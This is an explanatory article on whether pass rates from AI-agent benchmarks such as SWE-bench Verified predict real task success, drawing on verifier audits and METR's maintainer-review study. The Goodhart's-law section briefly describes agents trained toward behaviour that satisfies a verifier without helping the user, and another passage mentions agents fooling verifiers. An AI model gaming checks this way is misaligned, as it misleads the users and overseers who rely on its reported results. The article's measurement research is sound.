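# How far benchmark and verifier pass rates predict real task performance of AI agents

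## What does a pass rate measure, and what is it meant to predict?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools such as a terminal, a web browser or a database. Developers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, each with an automatic check, or verifier, that accepts or rejects what the agent produces. The pass rate is the share of attempts or tasks that the verifier accepts. It appears in announcements of new models and on public leaderboards. Caban (2026) points out in *Measurement Without Validity* that deployment decisions, safety certifications and claims of regulatory compliance all rely on such numbers.

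A pass rate measures the share of a benchmark's tasks that an agent passed. Using it to predict how the agent will perform at work requires a further inference, which can be badly wrong. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, reported in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that maintainers of three open-source software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark. That figure is adjusted for noise in the maintainers' decisions.

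### From a bug report to a score

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built the benchmark behind that finding from the history of open-source projects on GitHub, a site that hosts code. Users there file "issues", typically bug reports or feature requests. Someone then writes a change that resolves the issue and submits it as a "pull request", and the maintainers merge it into the project if they approve. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The human-written change in each task is its reference solution, which for code is also called a gold patch. A year later, 93 software developers screened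 a large sample of these tasks for unfair tests and vague descriptions, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the resulting 500 tasks.

One task that passed the screening concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The issue, a few lines long, reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code reads the variable `kern` before it has a value. The agent gets the issue and the codebase as it stood before the repair, but not the tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that a maintainer would see the same issue and code.

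From here on the model works in a loop. It writes a command, the harness executes it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to choose its next command. The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. In a competent run on the SymPy task, the model would probably search for `kernS`, reproduce the crash with the line from the issue, look for the path through the function on which `kern` never receives a value, edit the file and try again. How well this goes depends partly on the harness. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) presented an interface designed specifically for language models and found that it made them much better at editing files, moving around a codebase and running tests. OpenAI also found that GPT-4's score differed enormously from one harness to another. A pass rate therefore measures a model and a harness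 together, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines evaluating an agent in those terms.

When the agent stops, its edits become a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and add. The evaluation software applies the patch to the codebase and runs two sets of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human repair and passed after it. In the SymPy task, the test checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`, so a patch that suppressed the crash but returned something else would fail. The pass-to-pass tests passed before the repair and should still pass, so they guard against a fix that breaks something elsewhere. The patch gets credit only if it passes every test in both sets.

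The score is then the percentage of tasks resolved, so an agent that resolves 300 of the 500 scores 60%. Every task counts the same, although OpenAI's developers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take a person less than fifteen minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. An agent could therefore score 90% without resolving any of the long tasks. Agents also behave differently from run to run, which is why Anthropic recommends several attempts per task. An evaluator can then report the average, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes (pass@k), or the chance that all *k* pass (pass^k), and the same agent can score very differently on these measures.

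SWE-bench Verified is now a historical example for the leading models. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 because some tests rejected correct work and models had seen some of the solutions during training (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Both problems also occur in other benchmarks, and both are reasons to be careful about what the percentage means.

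### What different verifiers can observe

Unit tests, like the ones above, execute code and compare its behaviour with an expected result. They cover only the inputs their writers thought of, and they don't check whether the code is readable or fits the project's conventions. Jimenez and colleagues conceded in the original paper that tests alone could not guarantee reliable work, since model-written code was often less comprehensive, efficient or readable than human-written code.

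For tasks that don't produce code, a verifier can inspect the state of the environment after the agent has finished. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome. A booking agent's transcript may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. WebArena, a benchmark of web browser tasks, checks the underlying system to confirm that an order went through. OSWorld, which gives the agent a whole desktop computer, inspects files, application settings and database contents. These checks cover only what their author chose to inspect, so a check that the right reservation exists would not detect that the agent had also opened a stranger's records.

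Answer matching is an even simpler method, in which the verifier compares the agent's answer with a stored one. It suits questions with a single correct answer, such as what a company's revenue was in a given quarter. Because the verifier checks only the answer, a lucky guess passes. A strict comparison can also reject a correct answer in an unexpected format.

An LLM judge, a language model used as a verifier, can assess qualities that a database query cannot. Its instructions usually contain a rubric, a written list of criteria. For a customer-service agent, these might include whether the agent explained the resolution clearly and based it on the company's actual policy. However, the judge may give different verdicts on the same work, and Anthropic advises calibrating it against human graders. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) also warns that scores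 change when someone replaces the judge model or rewords its prompt, so a leaderboard may measure the judge as much as the agents.

Evaluators combine different kinds of checks. In Anthropic's example of a refund task, graders check that the refund went through, that the agent verified the customer's identity and kept the amount under a limit, that the conversation took no more than ten turns, and that the tone was right. An evaluator can require every check to pass or set a threshold for a weighted total, and the same transcripts will give a different pass rate under each rule.

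### False passes and false fails

A verifier gives a false pass when it accepts an attempt that did not complete the task, and a false fail when it rejects one that did.

| | The agent did the task | The agent did not do the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier accepts** | Correct pass: `kernS` now handles the reported expression and others like it | False pass: `kernS` handles the one expression in the test and still crashes on similar ones |
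| **Verifier rejects** | False fail: the repair works but lacks a warning message that the test demands word for word | Correct fail: the repair ignores a user setting, and a test with that setting switched off exposes the mistake |

The false pass in the table is hypothetical, but nothing in the SymPy task rules it out. The fail-to-pass test uses the same expression as the issue, so a patch that handled only that string and changed nothing else would pass it. OpenAI's annotators gave the test their best mark because no valid solution would fail it, but that mark covers only false fails. More generally, *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) says that the tests people attach to their pull requests are often too limited to distinguish a real repair from an apparent one.

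The false fail comes from a task in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reports that a function ignores its `copy` argument and asks whether he has missed something. The hidden test requires a deprecation warning, with wording the developers chose in a discussion the agent cannot read, so an agent that only made the argument work would fail. The correct fail is also real and comes from a task in Sphinx, a documentation generator. A model edited the right function but wrote it as if a certain setting were always on.

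A verifier's false rejections and false acceptances can cancel out. If 60 of 100 attempts succeed, and the verifier rejects 10 of those 60 and accepts 10 of the other 40, the pass rate is 60%, which is exactly right, but a fifth of the verdicts are wrong. That is acceptable for estimating the overall success rate, but not for relying on the verdict about a particular piece of work.

The table also depends on people agreeing about what counts as doing the task. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed the check on a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, although its solution served the customer better. This is a false fail for the customer, but the airline may well consider the fail correct.

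### Construct and predictive validity

Psychologists faced this kind of problem long before AI agents existed. A personality test yields a number, but nobody can observe the trait directly to check whether the number is correct. In the early 1950s, a committee on psychological tests tried to specify what test makers should investigate before publishing a test, and found that it had to distinguish several types of validity. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) examines the hardest of these types.

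To assess a test's predictive validity, an investigator gives people the test, later obtains an independent measure of the outcome he cares about, which psychologists call the criterion, and computes the correlation between the two. An employer might compare scores on an aptitude test with supervisors' ratings a year later. For a coding agent, the test score would be the pass rate, and the criterion might be the share of its changes that maintainers merge. If the investigator collects the criterion at the same time as the test score, Cronbach and Meehl use the term concurrent validity, and they group both kinds of validity as criterion-oriented.

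Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure. "Reasoning" and "software engineering ability" cannot be measured directly, so a benchmark's validity has to be supported by several kinds of evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies construct validity to language model benchmarks. Its criteria include whether the tasks represent all important aspects of the ability (content validity) and whether scores correlate with tests of similar abilities and only with those. AI researchers rarely present such evidence. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they mostly report a benchmark result as though it were the capability itself. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, call this habit "proxy displacement", in which an easily computed metric replaces a complicated real-world quality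 without evidence that the metric tracks that quality.

A score can be valid as a measure but not as a prediction, or the reverse. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) cites a remark by Narayanan and Kapoor that answering bar exam questions is not what lawyers do all day. The exam may measure legal knowledge well and still predict little about a model's work for a client. Conversely, if larger models both remember more leaked solutions and do better work, a contaminated benchmark could rank models quite accurately by the quality of their work while measuring memory.

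### Level, ranking and rate of progress

Whether a pass rate has predictive validity depends on what it is meant to predict, and people use the same number for three purposes. A company considering giving an agent its bug reports wants to know the level, meaning how many of them the agent will resolve. A developer choosing between two agents needs only their ranking. A forecaster wants to know the rate of progress from one year to the next.

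A little algebra shows why a score can serve one purpose and fail another. Let $p$ be the pass rate, $a$ the share of accepted attempts that would succeed as real work, and $b$ the share of rejected attempts that would have succeeded anyway. The real success rate is then

$$R = ap + b(1-p).$$

Estimating the level of real success requires actual values for $a$ and $b$. Suppose an agent passes 60% of tasks, half of its accepted work is usable, and none of its rejected work is. Its real success rate is then 30%, half its pass rate.

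If $a$ and $b$ are the same for every agent, and accepted work is more often usable than rejected work, then the agent with the higher pass rate is also better in practice, even if pass rates are far from real success rates. METR accordingly disputes the naive reading of a pass rate as a real success rate, but does not claim that benchmarks are useless for comparing models. But $a$ may differ between agents. An agent that passes 60% of tasks, with half of its accepted work usable, produces accepted and usable work on 30% of tasks. An agent that passes 50%, with 70% of its accepted work usable, does so on 35%. Patel and colleagues define predictive validity with ranking in mind, as the correlation between agents' ranks on the benchmark and their ranks on tasks outside it. This correlation can be perfect even when every pass rate differs from the real success rate, because halving all the scores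 would leave the ranks unchanged.

Pass rates can predict the rate of progress only if $a$ and $b$ stay constant over time. Suppose rejected work is still worthless, and the pass rate rises from 40% to 60% while the usable share of accepted work falls from 60% to 40%. Real success stays at 24%. If the usable share instead rises from 40% to 60%, real success rises from 16% to 36%, a much larger relative gain than the pass rate shows. Even if both values stay constant, real success rises by fewer percentage points than the pass rate. If half of accepted work is usable, a ten-point gain on the benchmark means a five-point gain in real success.

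### What has to hold for a pass to predict a success

Most of what can go wrong is in $a$. An accepted attempt represents success at work only if the verdict is correct and the person who receives the result finds it acceptable. Acceptability requires more than correctness, as the maintainers in METR's study showed. The agent must also be able to repeat the success and carry it over to tasks outside the benchmark.

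These requirements multiply. If nine tenths of passes are correct, seven tenths of the correct ones are acceptable and eight tenths of those would repeat on new work, about half of the passes survive. Caban builds a similar model around stages of the evaluation. In his example, 30% of the valid signal is lost when tasks are generated, 20% in the simulation of users and 25% in the judging, which leaves 42%. He rightly calls the model a heuristic and not a theorem, because multiplying is exact only if each share refers to the cases that survived the step before, and separate studies of separate benchmarks seldom report such shares. His model also counts every flaw as a loss of validity, regardless of direction, whereas a false fail means that the agent is better than its score. The term $b$ in the formula accounts for false fails, and it may not be small for a benchmark with overly strict tests.

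The remaining condition is that the values of $a$ and $b$ stay the same over time. They may change once developers train and select agents for a high pass rate, because this favours whatever raises the rate, including behaviour that satisfies the verifier but does nothing for the user. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful when people make it a target. A careful study of how pass rates relate to real work can therefore be correct when it is published but misleading about the next generation of agents.

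## How often does the check itself give the wrong verdict?

A pass can only predict success at work if the verdict is correct, and auditors have found that verdicts are wrong fairly often. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in one leading coding benchmark are broken. In a sample of recorded failures by computer-use agents, about 15% should not have counted against the agent. The first figure is a share of tasks and the second is a share of verdicts, and neither directly measures how far a pass rate is from the true success rate. Both figures concern good-faith attempts, and agents that try to fool a verifier are a separate problem.

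A verifier rejects correct work when it tests for something the task didn't ask for, and accepts incomplete work when it doesn't test for something the task did ask for. Coding benchmarks are prone to both errors because developers write pull request tests to confirm one particular change and can settle everything else in discussion with the maintainers.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up a checklist for benchmark developers with two main conditions. Outcome validity requires that the verifier accept an attempt exactly when the agent did the task. Task validity requires that an agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. The checklist includes practical questions under each condition, such as whether a check on a database also looks at records that should have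 stayed the same. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in outcome validity in seven and in task validity in seven.

A failed checklist item does not show how often a benchmark gives the wrong verdict, so experiments also measured the effect of some flaws. τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent passes these tasks if the database is unchanged at the end. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, slightly more than the 35% passed by an agent based on GPT-4o. KernelBench, which tests agents on writing programs for graphics processors, ran the programs on random numbers but never varied the shape or memory layout of the data. This overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. OSWorld understated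 performance because websites had changed since its release. The changes broke 13 of its 46 browser tasks and lowered one agent's score on that part of the benchmark by 28 points.

### Two audits of coding benchmarks

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified covered the 138 tasks, out of 500, that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team re-checked any problem they raised. The reviewers found material flaws in the tests or description of 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

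In most of the flawed tasks, the tests required more than the task description specified. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced a specific implementation. One example is from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for pylint to show type hints in the diagrams it draws. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails with an import error before any test of its behaviour runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. For example, a SymPy pull request fixed three problems with a function called `nthroot_mod`. The benchmark's description covers only one of them but the tests cover all three, and models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

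The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks. OpenAI picked them because a capable model had trouble with them, and tasks with unfair tests are likely to be among those. If the other 362 tasks contain no such flaws, the flawed share of the whole benchmark is 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. That is still enough to matter at the top of the leaderboard. An agent that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, and the best reported score was 80.9%. (Some models did pass tasks of this kind, apparently because they had seen the solutions in training.)

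The same selection makes the audit poor at finding lenient tests, because models tend to pass tasks whose tests accept half-finished work. The evidence on lenient tests comes from UTBoost, in which Zhu and colleagues wrote additional tests. They found that agents had passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with incorrect patches, and that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result.

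OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer and more realistic coding tasks, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each of these by running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final judgment. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each of the 286, and their judgments gave 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. The estimate of about 30% lies between the two results.

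OpenAI sorted the flaws into four types:

- overly strict tests, which enforce details that the prompt doesn't specify;
- underspecified prompts, which leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer;
- low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested feature, so that an incomplete repair can pass;
- misleading prompts, which point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

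Of these types, only low-coverage tests mainly produce false passes, and the two groups of reviewers disagreed most about them. Low coverage was the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the pipeline. Nobody rechecked the 445 tasks that passed the first filter, so both totals assume that the filter missed no problems.

A broken task also doesn't always give the wrong verdict. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which leaves about 144 failed tasks. Even if all of those failures were on broken tasks, a model with that score must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the pipeline called broken, or at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers called broken. Some of those passes may be incomplete work that the tests didn't catch. In others, the agent may have guessed the unstated detail or already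 known it. Simply adding the share of broken tasks to a score, or subtracting it, therefore doesn't correct the score.

### Recorded failures of computer-use agents

Counting wrong verdicts requires examining individual attempts. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Each record included the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two language models labelled every attempt. Two groups of people, working independently, labelled 104 of them, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause.

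Dong and colleagues concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts were wrong (15.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 22%). In 16 of these cases, the agent had done the task and the verifier rejected it. In the other seven, the task was impossible in the environment provided. One OSWorld task, for example, involves the battery percentage on a virtual machine that has no battery. Only the 16 are false fails, because the agent didn't complete the seven impossible tasks. A fair evaluator would drop those seven from the benchmark.

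The rates differed a lot between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Failures examined | Agent had done the task | Task was impossible | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

WebArena's errors came from answer matching. In one case, an agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the verifier marked the answer wrong. AssistantBench sends agents onto the live web, where they ran into dead search engines and CAPTCHAs. The WorkArena sample contained no errors, possibly because WorkArena checks records and fields in ServiceNow, a business software platform. A database field usually has one right value, unlike an answer in words, which can take many forms.

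These samples are too small to establish how good each verifier is. If a tenth of WorkArena's recorded failures were wrong, a sample of 24 would have about an 8% chance of containing none of the wrong ones. The 95% interval for WebArena runs from about 10% to 42%. The labels are also uncertain. On the 104 attempts that everyone reviewed, the share of verdicts labeled wrong ranged from 7.7% for one language model to 20.2% for one group of people, although this set was designed to include the most contentious cases.

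The share of failures that were really successes also differs from the share of successes that the verifier rejects. Dong and colleagues found that 10.7% of failures were in fact completed tasks. If an agent passes 40 of 100 attempts, all of them correctly, and the same share of its 60 failures were completed tasks, then it completed about 46 tasks and the verifier rejected about 14% of its correct work. The total would be lower if some passes were false, but Dong and colleagues looked only at failures and make no claim about passes.

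### Incomplete work that passes

False passes are harder to find, because somebody has to notice what is missing from work that looks finished. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty in *Veritas* by constructing faulty attempts and running them through the official verifiers. They had built a system that generates verifiers and needed to know which official verdicts they could compare it with.

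Zhang and colleagues took each reference solution in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and removed one hunk (a block of neighbouring changes) at a time. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these reduced patches still got full marks. Counting these tasks as false passes assumes that every hunk is necessary. Removing single lines instead gave 50 tasks, but they discarded that result because on at least 18 of them the missing line was only a comment or documentation. DeepSWE's developers wrote its checks by hand to accept any implementation that provides the requested function, which should prevent the false fails that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified but evidently doesn't prevent false passes.

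The checks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, had more varied problems. Zhang and colleagues had a language model read the verifiers of 82 tasks, about 43,000 lines of code, and it reported 723 suspected defects. A second model tried to refute each one and failed for 158. The researchers could run counterexamples for 70 of these, which confirmed 36 defects and refuted two. Most of the other tests were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks in the researchers' environment. The confirmed defects affect 27 of the 82 tasks. The number rises to 62 if the unrefuted defects that were untested or had inconclusive tests are also real.

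Most of the surviving defects made the verifier too lenient. In one task, the agent must process a set of customer transactions, and the verifier compares five totals but never checks which customer each transaction belongs to. An attempt that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer" got full marks. Another verifier searches for five text patterns in a script for analysing survival times, and it passed a solution that had replaced the survival times with random numbers. Other defects made the verifier too strict. For example, one verifier gave zero to standard commands for SLURM, which schedules jobs on computing clusters.

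τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, has similar gaps. On 33 of 146 tasks the verifier rejected an agent that did nothing but accepted at least one near miss, such as a run with one required step missing. On those tasks it caught only 53% of the near misses on average. On another 24, doing nothing passed the comparison of databases. However, no τ²-bench verifier rejected a correct alternative.

A constructed counterexample proves that a wrong attempt can pass, but it is little evidence of how often agents produce such attempts, so 36 out of 106 is not a rate of false passes. The method can also produce evidence that a benchmark's tests work. On 138 of 140 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the tests consistently rejected an empty patch and, wherever Zhang and colleagues could construct one, a version of the reference solution with one of its added lines removed. This suggests that the tests catch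 crude omissions, but the incorrect patches in the UTBoost study were subtler.

### Robot simulations and office documents

In benchmarks for simulated robots, the balance between false passes and false fails depends on who wrote the checks. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited the verifiers of 142 tasks from three such benchmarks. A language model compared each task's instruction with its verifier's code, proposed situations in which the two would disagree, and staged them in the simulator. A second model judged the resulting images without seeing the code. The audit confirmed 61 defects in 49 tasks, of which 40 caused false passes and 21 caused false fails. Two people independently reviewed the defects and agreed with all of them.

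In RoboCasa365, 17 of the 18 defects let incomplete work pass. For example, a straw lying across the rim of a cup counted as being inside it. In RoboDojo, nine of the 12 defects caused valid work to be rejected, always because the verifier imposed a requirement that wasn't in the instruction. RoboTwin 2.0 had 20 defects that let incomplete work pass and 11 that caused valid work to be rejected. About half of them arose because the verifier checked an indirect signal, such as the command to open the gripper, instead of checking whether the gripper had let go. Song and colleagues point out that developers typically validate these verifiers on a scripted expert, which always completes the task in the same way. This doesn't test how the verifier treats attempts that are unfinished or that complete the task in an unusual way.

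The verifier for DocOps, a benchmark in which agents edit spreadsheets, presentations, PDFs and text documents, did well in two tests. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) report in *DOCOPS* that a human auditor agreed with 122 of 128 sampled verdicts (95.3%). The six errors were three false passes and three false fails. The researchers also damaged 36 correct outputs in five different ways each, and the verifier detected 174 of the 180 damaged files.

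The design of the checks helps to explain this. The verifier checks that the file has the properties the task requires and that the agent left everything else alone, rather than comparing the whole file with a stored answer. In one spreadsheet task, the agent has to compute a total. The verifier accepts several kinds of formula and recalculates the result, but it rejects a typed number, even the right one, because the number wouldn't update if the data changed. Jiang and colleagues also wrote the tasks themselves and specified in each what the agent should change and what it should preserve. Tasks taken from old pull requests seldom specify this.

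The benchmark's developers audited it themselves, using a single auditor, and a sample of 128 is compatible with an error rate between about 2% and 10%. The result still shows that a programmed verifier can be right most of the time on tasks with many valid solutions.

### Correcting a pass rate for known errors

An evaluator who knows how often a verifier accepts wrong work and rejects correct work can estimate the true success rate from the pass rate. Epidemiologists do the same to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Let $q$ be the observed pass rate and $p$ the true success rate, the share of attempts that completed the task. (In the earlier formula for success at work, $p$ was the pass rate.) Let $s$ be the share of correct work that the verifier accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong work that it accepts.

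Correct attempts make up a share $p$ of the total, and the verifier accepts $s$ of them. Wrong attempts make up the other $1-p$, and it accepts $f$ of those. The pass rate is therefore

$$q = ps + (1-p)f = f + p(s-f),$$

and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

Suppose an agent passes 60% of tasks and the verifier accepts 95% of correct work. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong work, the true success rate is $0.50/0.85$, or about 59%, close to the pass rate. If it accepts 20% of wrong work, the true success rate is $0.40/0.75$, or about 53%.

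Anyone who has to rely on a particular piece of accepted work needs a different number, the share of passes that are correct:

$$\frac{ps}{q}.$$

This is about 93% in the first case, so about one pass in fourteen is wrong, and 84% in the second.

The same verifier can overstate a weak agent's success rate and understate a strong one's. With $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.10$, an agent that correctly completes 90% of tasks gets a pass rate of 86.5%. An agent that correctly completes 5% gets about 14%, and two thirds of its passes are false, because it produces much more wrong work for the verifier to accept by mistake. False passes therefore do the most damage on very hard benchmarks, where the first few successes attract attention.

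If two agents have the same $s$ and $f$, the verifier in this example also shrinks the measured difference between the agents to 85% of its true size, since $s-f = 0.85$.

### When the error rates differ between agents

The correction assumes that the error rates are known and stable, but most of the audits above don't report them. The share of broken tasks is neither $s$ nor $f$, and a sample of only failures can't be used to estimate how much wrong work passes.

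The assumption of stability is also doubtful, as the robot benchmarks show. After their audit, Song and colleagues repaired the faulty verifiers and rescored the same attempts. The table gives their results for the five robot-control models they tested on RoboTwin 2.0. The last column is calculated from their figures, assuming the repaired verifier is always right.

| Model | Pass rate, original verifier | Pass rate, repaired verifier | Share of original passes that were false | Share of wrong work accepted ($f$) |
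|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA 2.0 | 93.9% | 90.8% | 3.4% | about 35% |
| LingBot-VA | 93.1% | 90.0% | 3.3% | about 31% |
| Evo-1 | 68.3% | 65.5% | 5.8% | about 12% |
| X-VLA | 64.9% | 61.6% | 6.2% | about 10% |
| π0.5 | 46.2% | 42.3% | 10.2% | about 8% |

The original verifier accepted about 8% of the weakest model's failures but about a third of the two strongest models' failures. This is probably because a weak model often fails in ways that any check would catch, while a larger share of a strong model's few failures are near misses. Correcting LingBot-VA's score using the verifier's error rates on π0.5 would have raised it from 93% to about 95%, but its score under the repaired verifier is 90%.

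The differences can be much larger on a single task. When the task was to ring a bell, π0.5 lost all its successes under the repaired verifier, because its gripper had stopped above the bell without touching it. LingBot-VA lost none, and X-VLA fell from 95% to 20%. Across whole benchmarks, the models kept their order, but some of the gaps between them changed considerably. On RoboDojo, where the original verifier was too strict, VPP rose from 30.0% to 39.1% and almost matched the leader, which rose from 35.5% to 40.0%.

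An evaluator can review a random sample of the agent's own passes and failures instead of relying on error rates measured on other agents. Suppose the agent passes 60% of tasks, and reviewers check 100 of its passes and 100 of its failures. They find that 93 of the passes are correct and 7 of the failures were really successes. The true success rate is then about $0.60 \times 0.93 + 0.40 \times 0.07$, or 59%, with a sampling margin of about four points either way. This agrees with the first example above, but the method requires 200 careful reviews for each new agent.

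## Would people accept the work that passes?

Maintainers may reject a patch that fixes the reported bug if it is hard to read, ignores the project's conventions or breaks something the tests don't cover. In a 2026 study, METR measured how often this happens by having maintainers review patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified.

METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, a testing tool for Python. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 issues, or about a fifth of the benchmark. Of these, 265 had passed the tests, and the 31 that had failed served as a separate check. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and didn't know which patches came from a model. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being ready to merge.

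On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the issues, and the maintainers accepted their work on about 21%, a raw gap of 34.9 percentage points. Maintainers accepted only about 37% of the passing patches.

### The human baseline

Maintainers also reject good work, so the raw gap overstates the problem. To estimate by how much, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average, they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to mergeable, so most of the disagreement seems to have been about finishing touches, on which maintainers differ.

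METR therefore divides every merge rate by 68%. If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of issues, its adjusted score is 50%, meaning that they accept its patches half as often as the human ones. The pass rates need no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests. After the adjustment, merge rates are on average 24.2 percentage points below pass rates, with a standard error of 2.7, and maintainers would merge roughly half of the passing work.

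This adjustment is the same correction used for an imperfect verifier, with $s = 0.68$ and $f = 0$. It assumes that maintainers wrongly reject 32% of mergeable patches and never accept an unmergeable one. The second assumption favours the agents. If maintainers also accepted 10% of unmergeable patches, the mergeable share of passing work would be $(0.37-0.10)/(0.68-0.10)$, or about 47%, instead of 54%.

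The baseline is also uncertain, because it comes from only 47 patches. The true figure could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, and METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap would be about 17 points with a baseline of 54% and 30 points with a baseline of 80%, so it is substantial either way. Some maintainers may also have recognised the human patches, which would have raised the baseline and made the agents look worse. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents.

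The study also assumes that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. This is questionable because OpenAI found many overly strict tests in the benchmark. METR used the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues, to check the assumption. A valid patch had failed the tests on only one of those issues. METR hadn't picked the 31 at random, but adjusting the results for this error rate barely changed them.

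### Why maintainers rejected passing patches

The mildest reason for rejection was poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that didn't follow the project's standards. More seriously, some patches broke other code, and some had core failures, meaning they didn't resolve the issue or contained bugs. A patch with a core failure is a false pass, but one with poor code quality may be a correct pass, because the tests only check behaviour.

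Maintainers' reasons for rejecting passing patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core failures among its passing patches. Claude Opus 4 improved mostly by producing patches with only code quality problems where earlier ones had failed the tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved on quality. GPT-5's code quality was much worse than the Anthropic models', although it passed the tests about as often as the best of them. Agents with nearly the same pass rate can therefore leave users with quite different amounts of cleanup.

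An earlier METR study, from August 2025, estimated how long the cleaning up takes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average, and the developers' patches averaged over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in SWE-bench Verified. The agent passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR staff reviewed 15 of the agent's patches in detail and judged that none could be merged as they were.

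That zero is weak evidence, because only four of the 15 had passed the tests. If half of all passing patches were mergeable, a sample of four would still contain no mergeable patches about one time in sixteen. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, three had formatting or type problems, and one had a fault in its core function. The reviewers estimated that each patch would take at least 15 minutes to fix, with an average of 26. The average is about a third of the time the original work took, so a patch that nobody would merge may still complete much of the work.

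METR calls these estimates very rough. The two projects also have unusually high standards for documentation and testing, which large projects with hundreds of contributors need. A script that one person will run twice doesn't need to meet those standards, so passing a test suite may be a much better guide to whether its owner would accept it.

### Weak evidence of a growing gap

If the gap grows with each generation of models, pass rates also exaggerate progress. METR fitted a straight line to the five models' pass rates and another to their adjusted merge rates. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than pass rates (standard error 5.5). A 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20 points, so the data are compatible with no difference between the two trends.

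The result also depends on which models are in the sample. Keeping only those that were state of the art at release removes GPT-5 and reduces the difference to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The average gap between the pass rate and the merge rate is still 20.6 points. That gap appears in all three projects, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest, but in scikit-learn the merge rate rose faster than the pass rate.

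Even a real difference of this size wouldn't show that maintainers were accepting a smaller share of passing patches. The pass rate rose by about 35 points between the first model and the last, so if maintainers had accepted a constant 54% of passing patches, the merge rate would have risen by only about 19 points.

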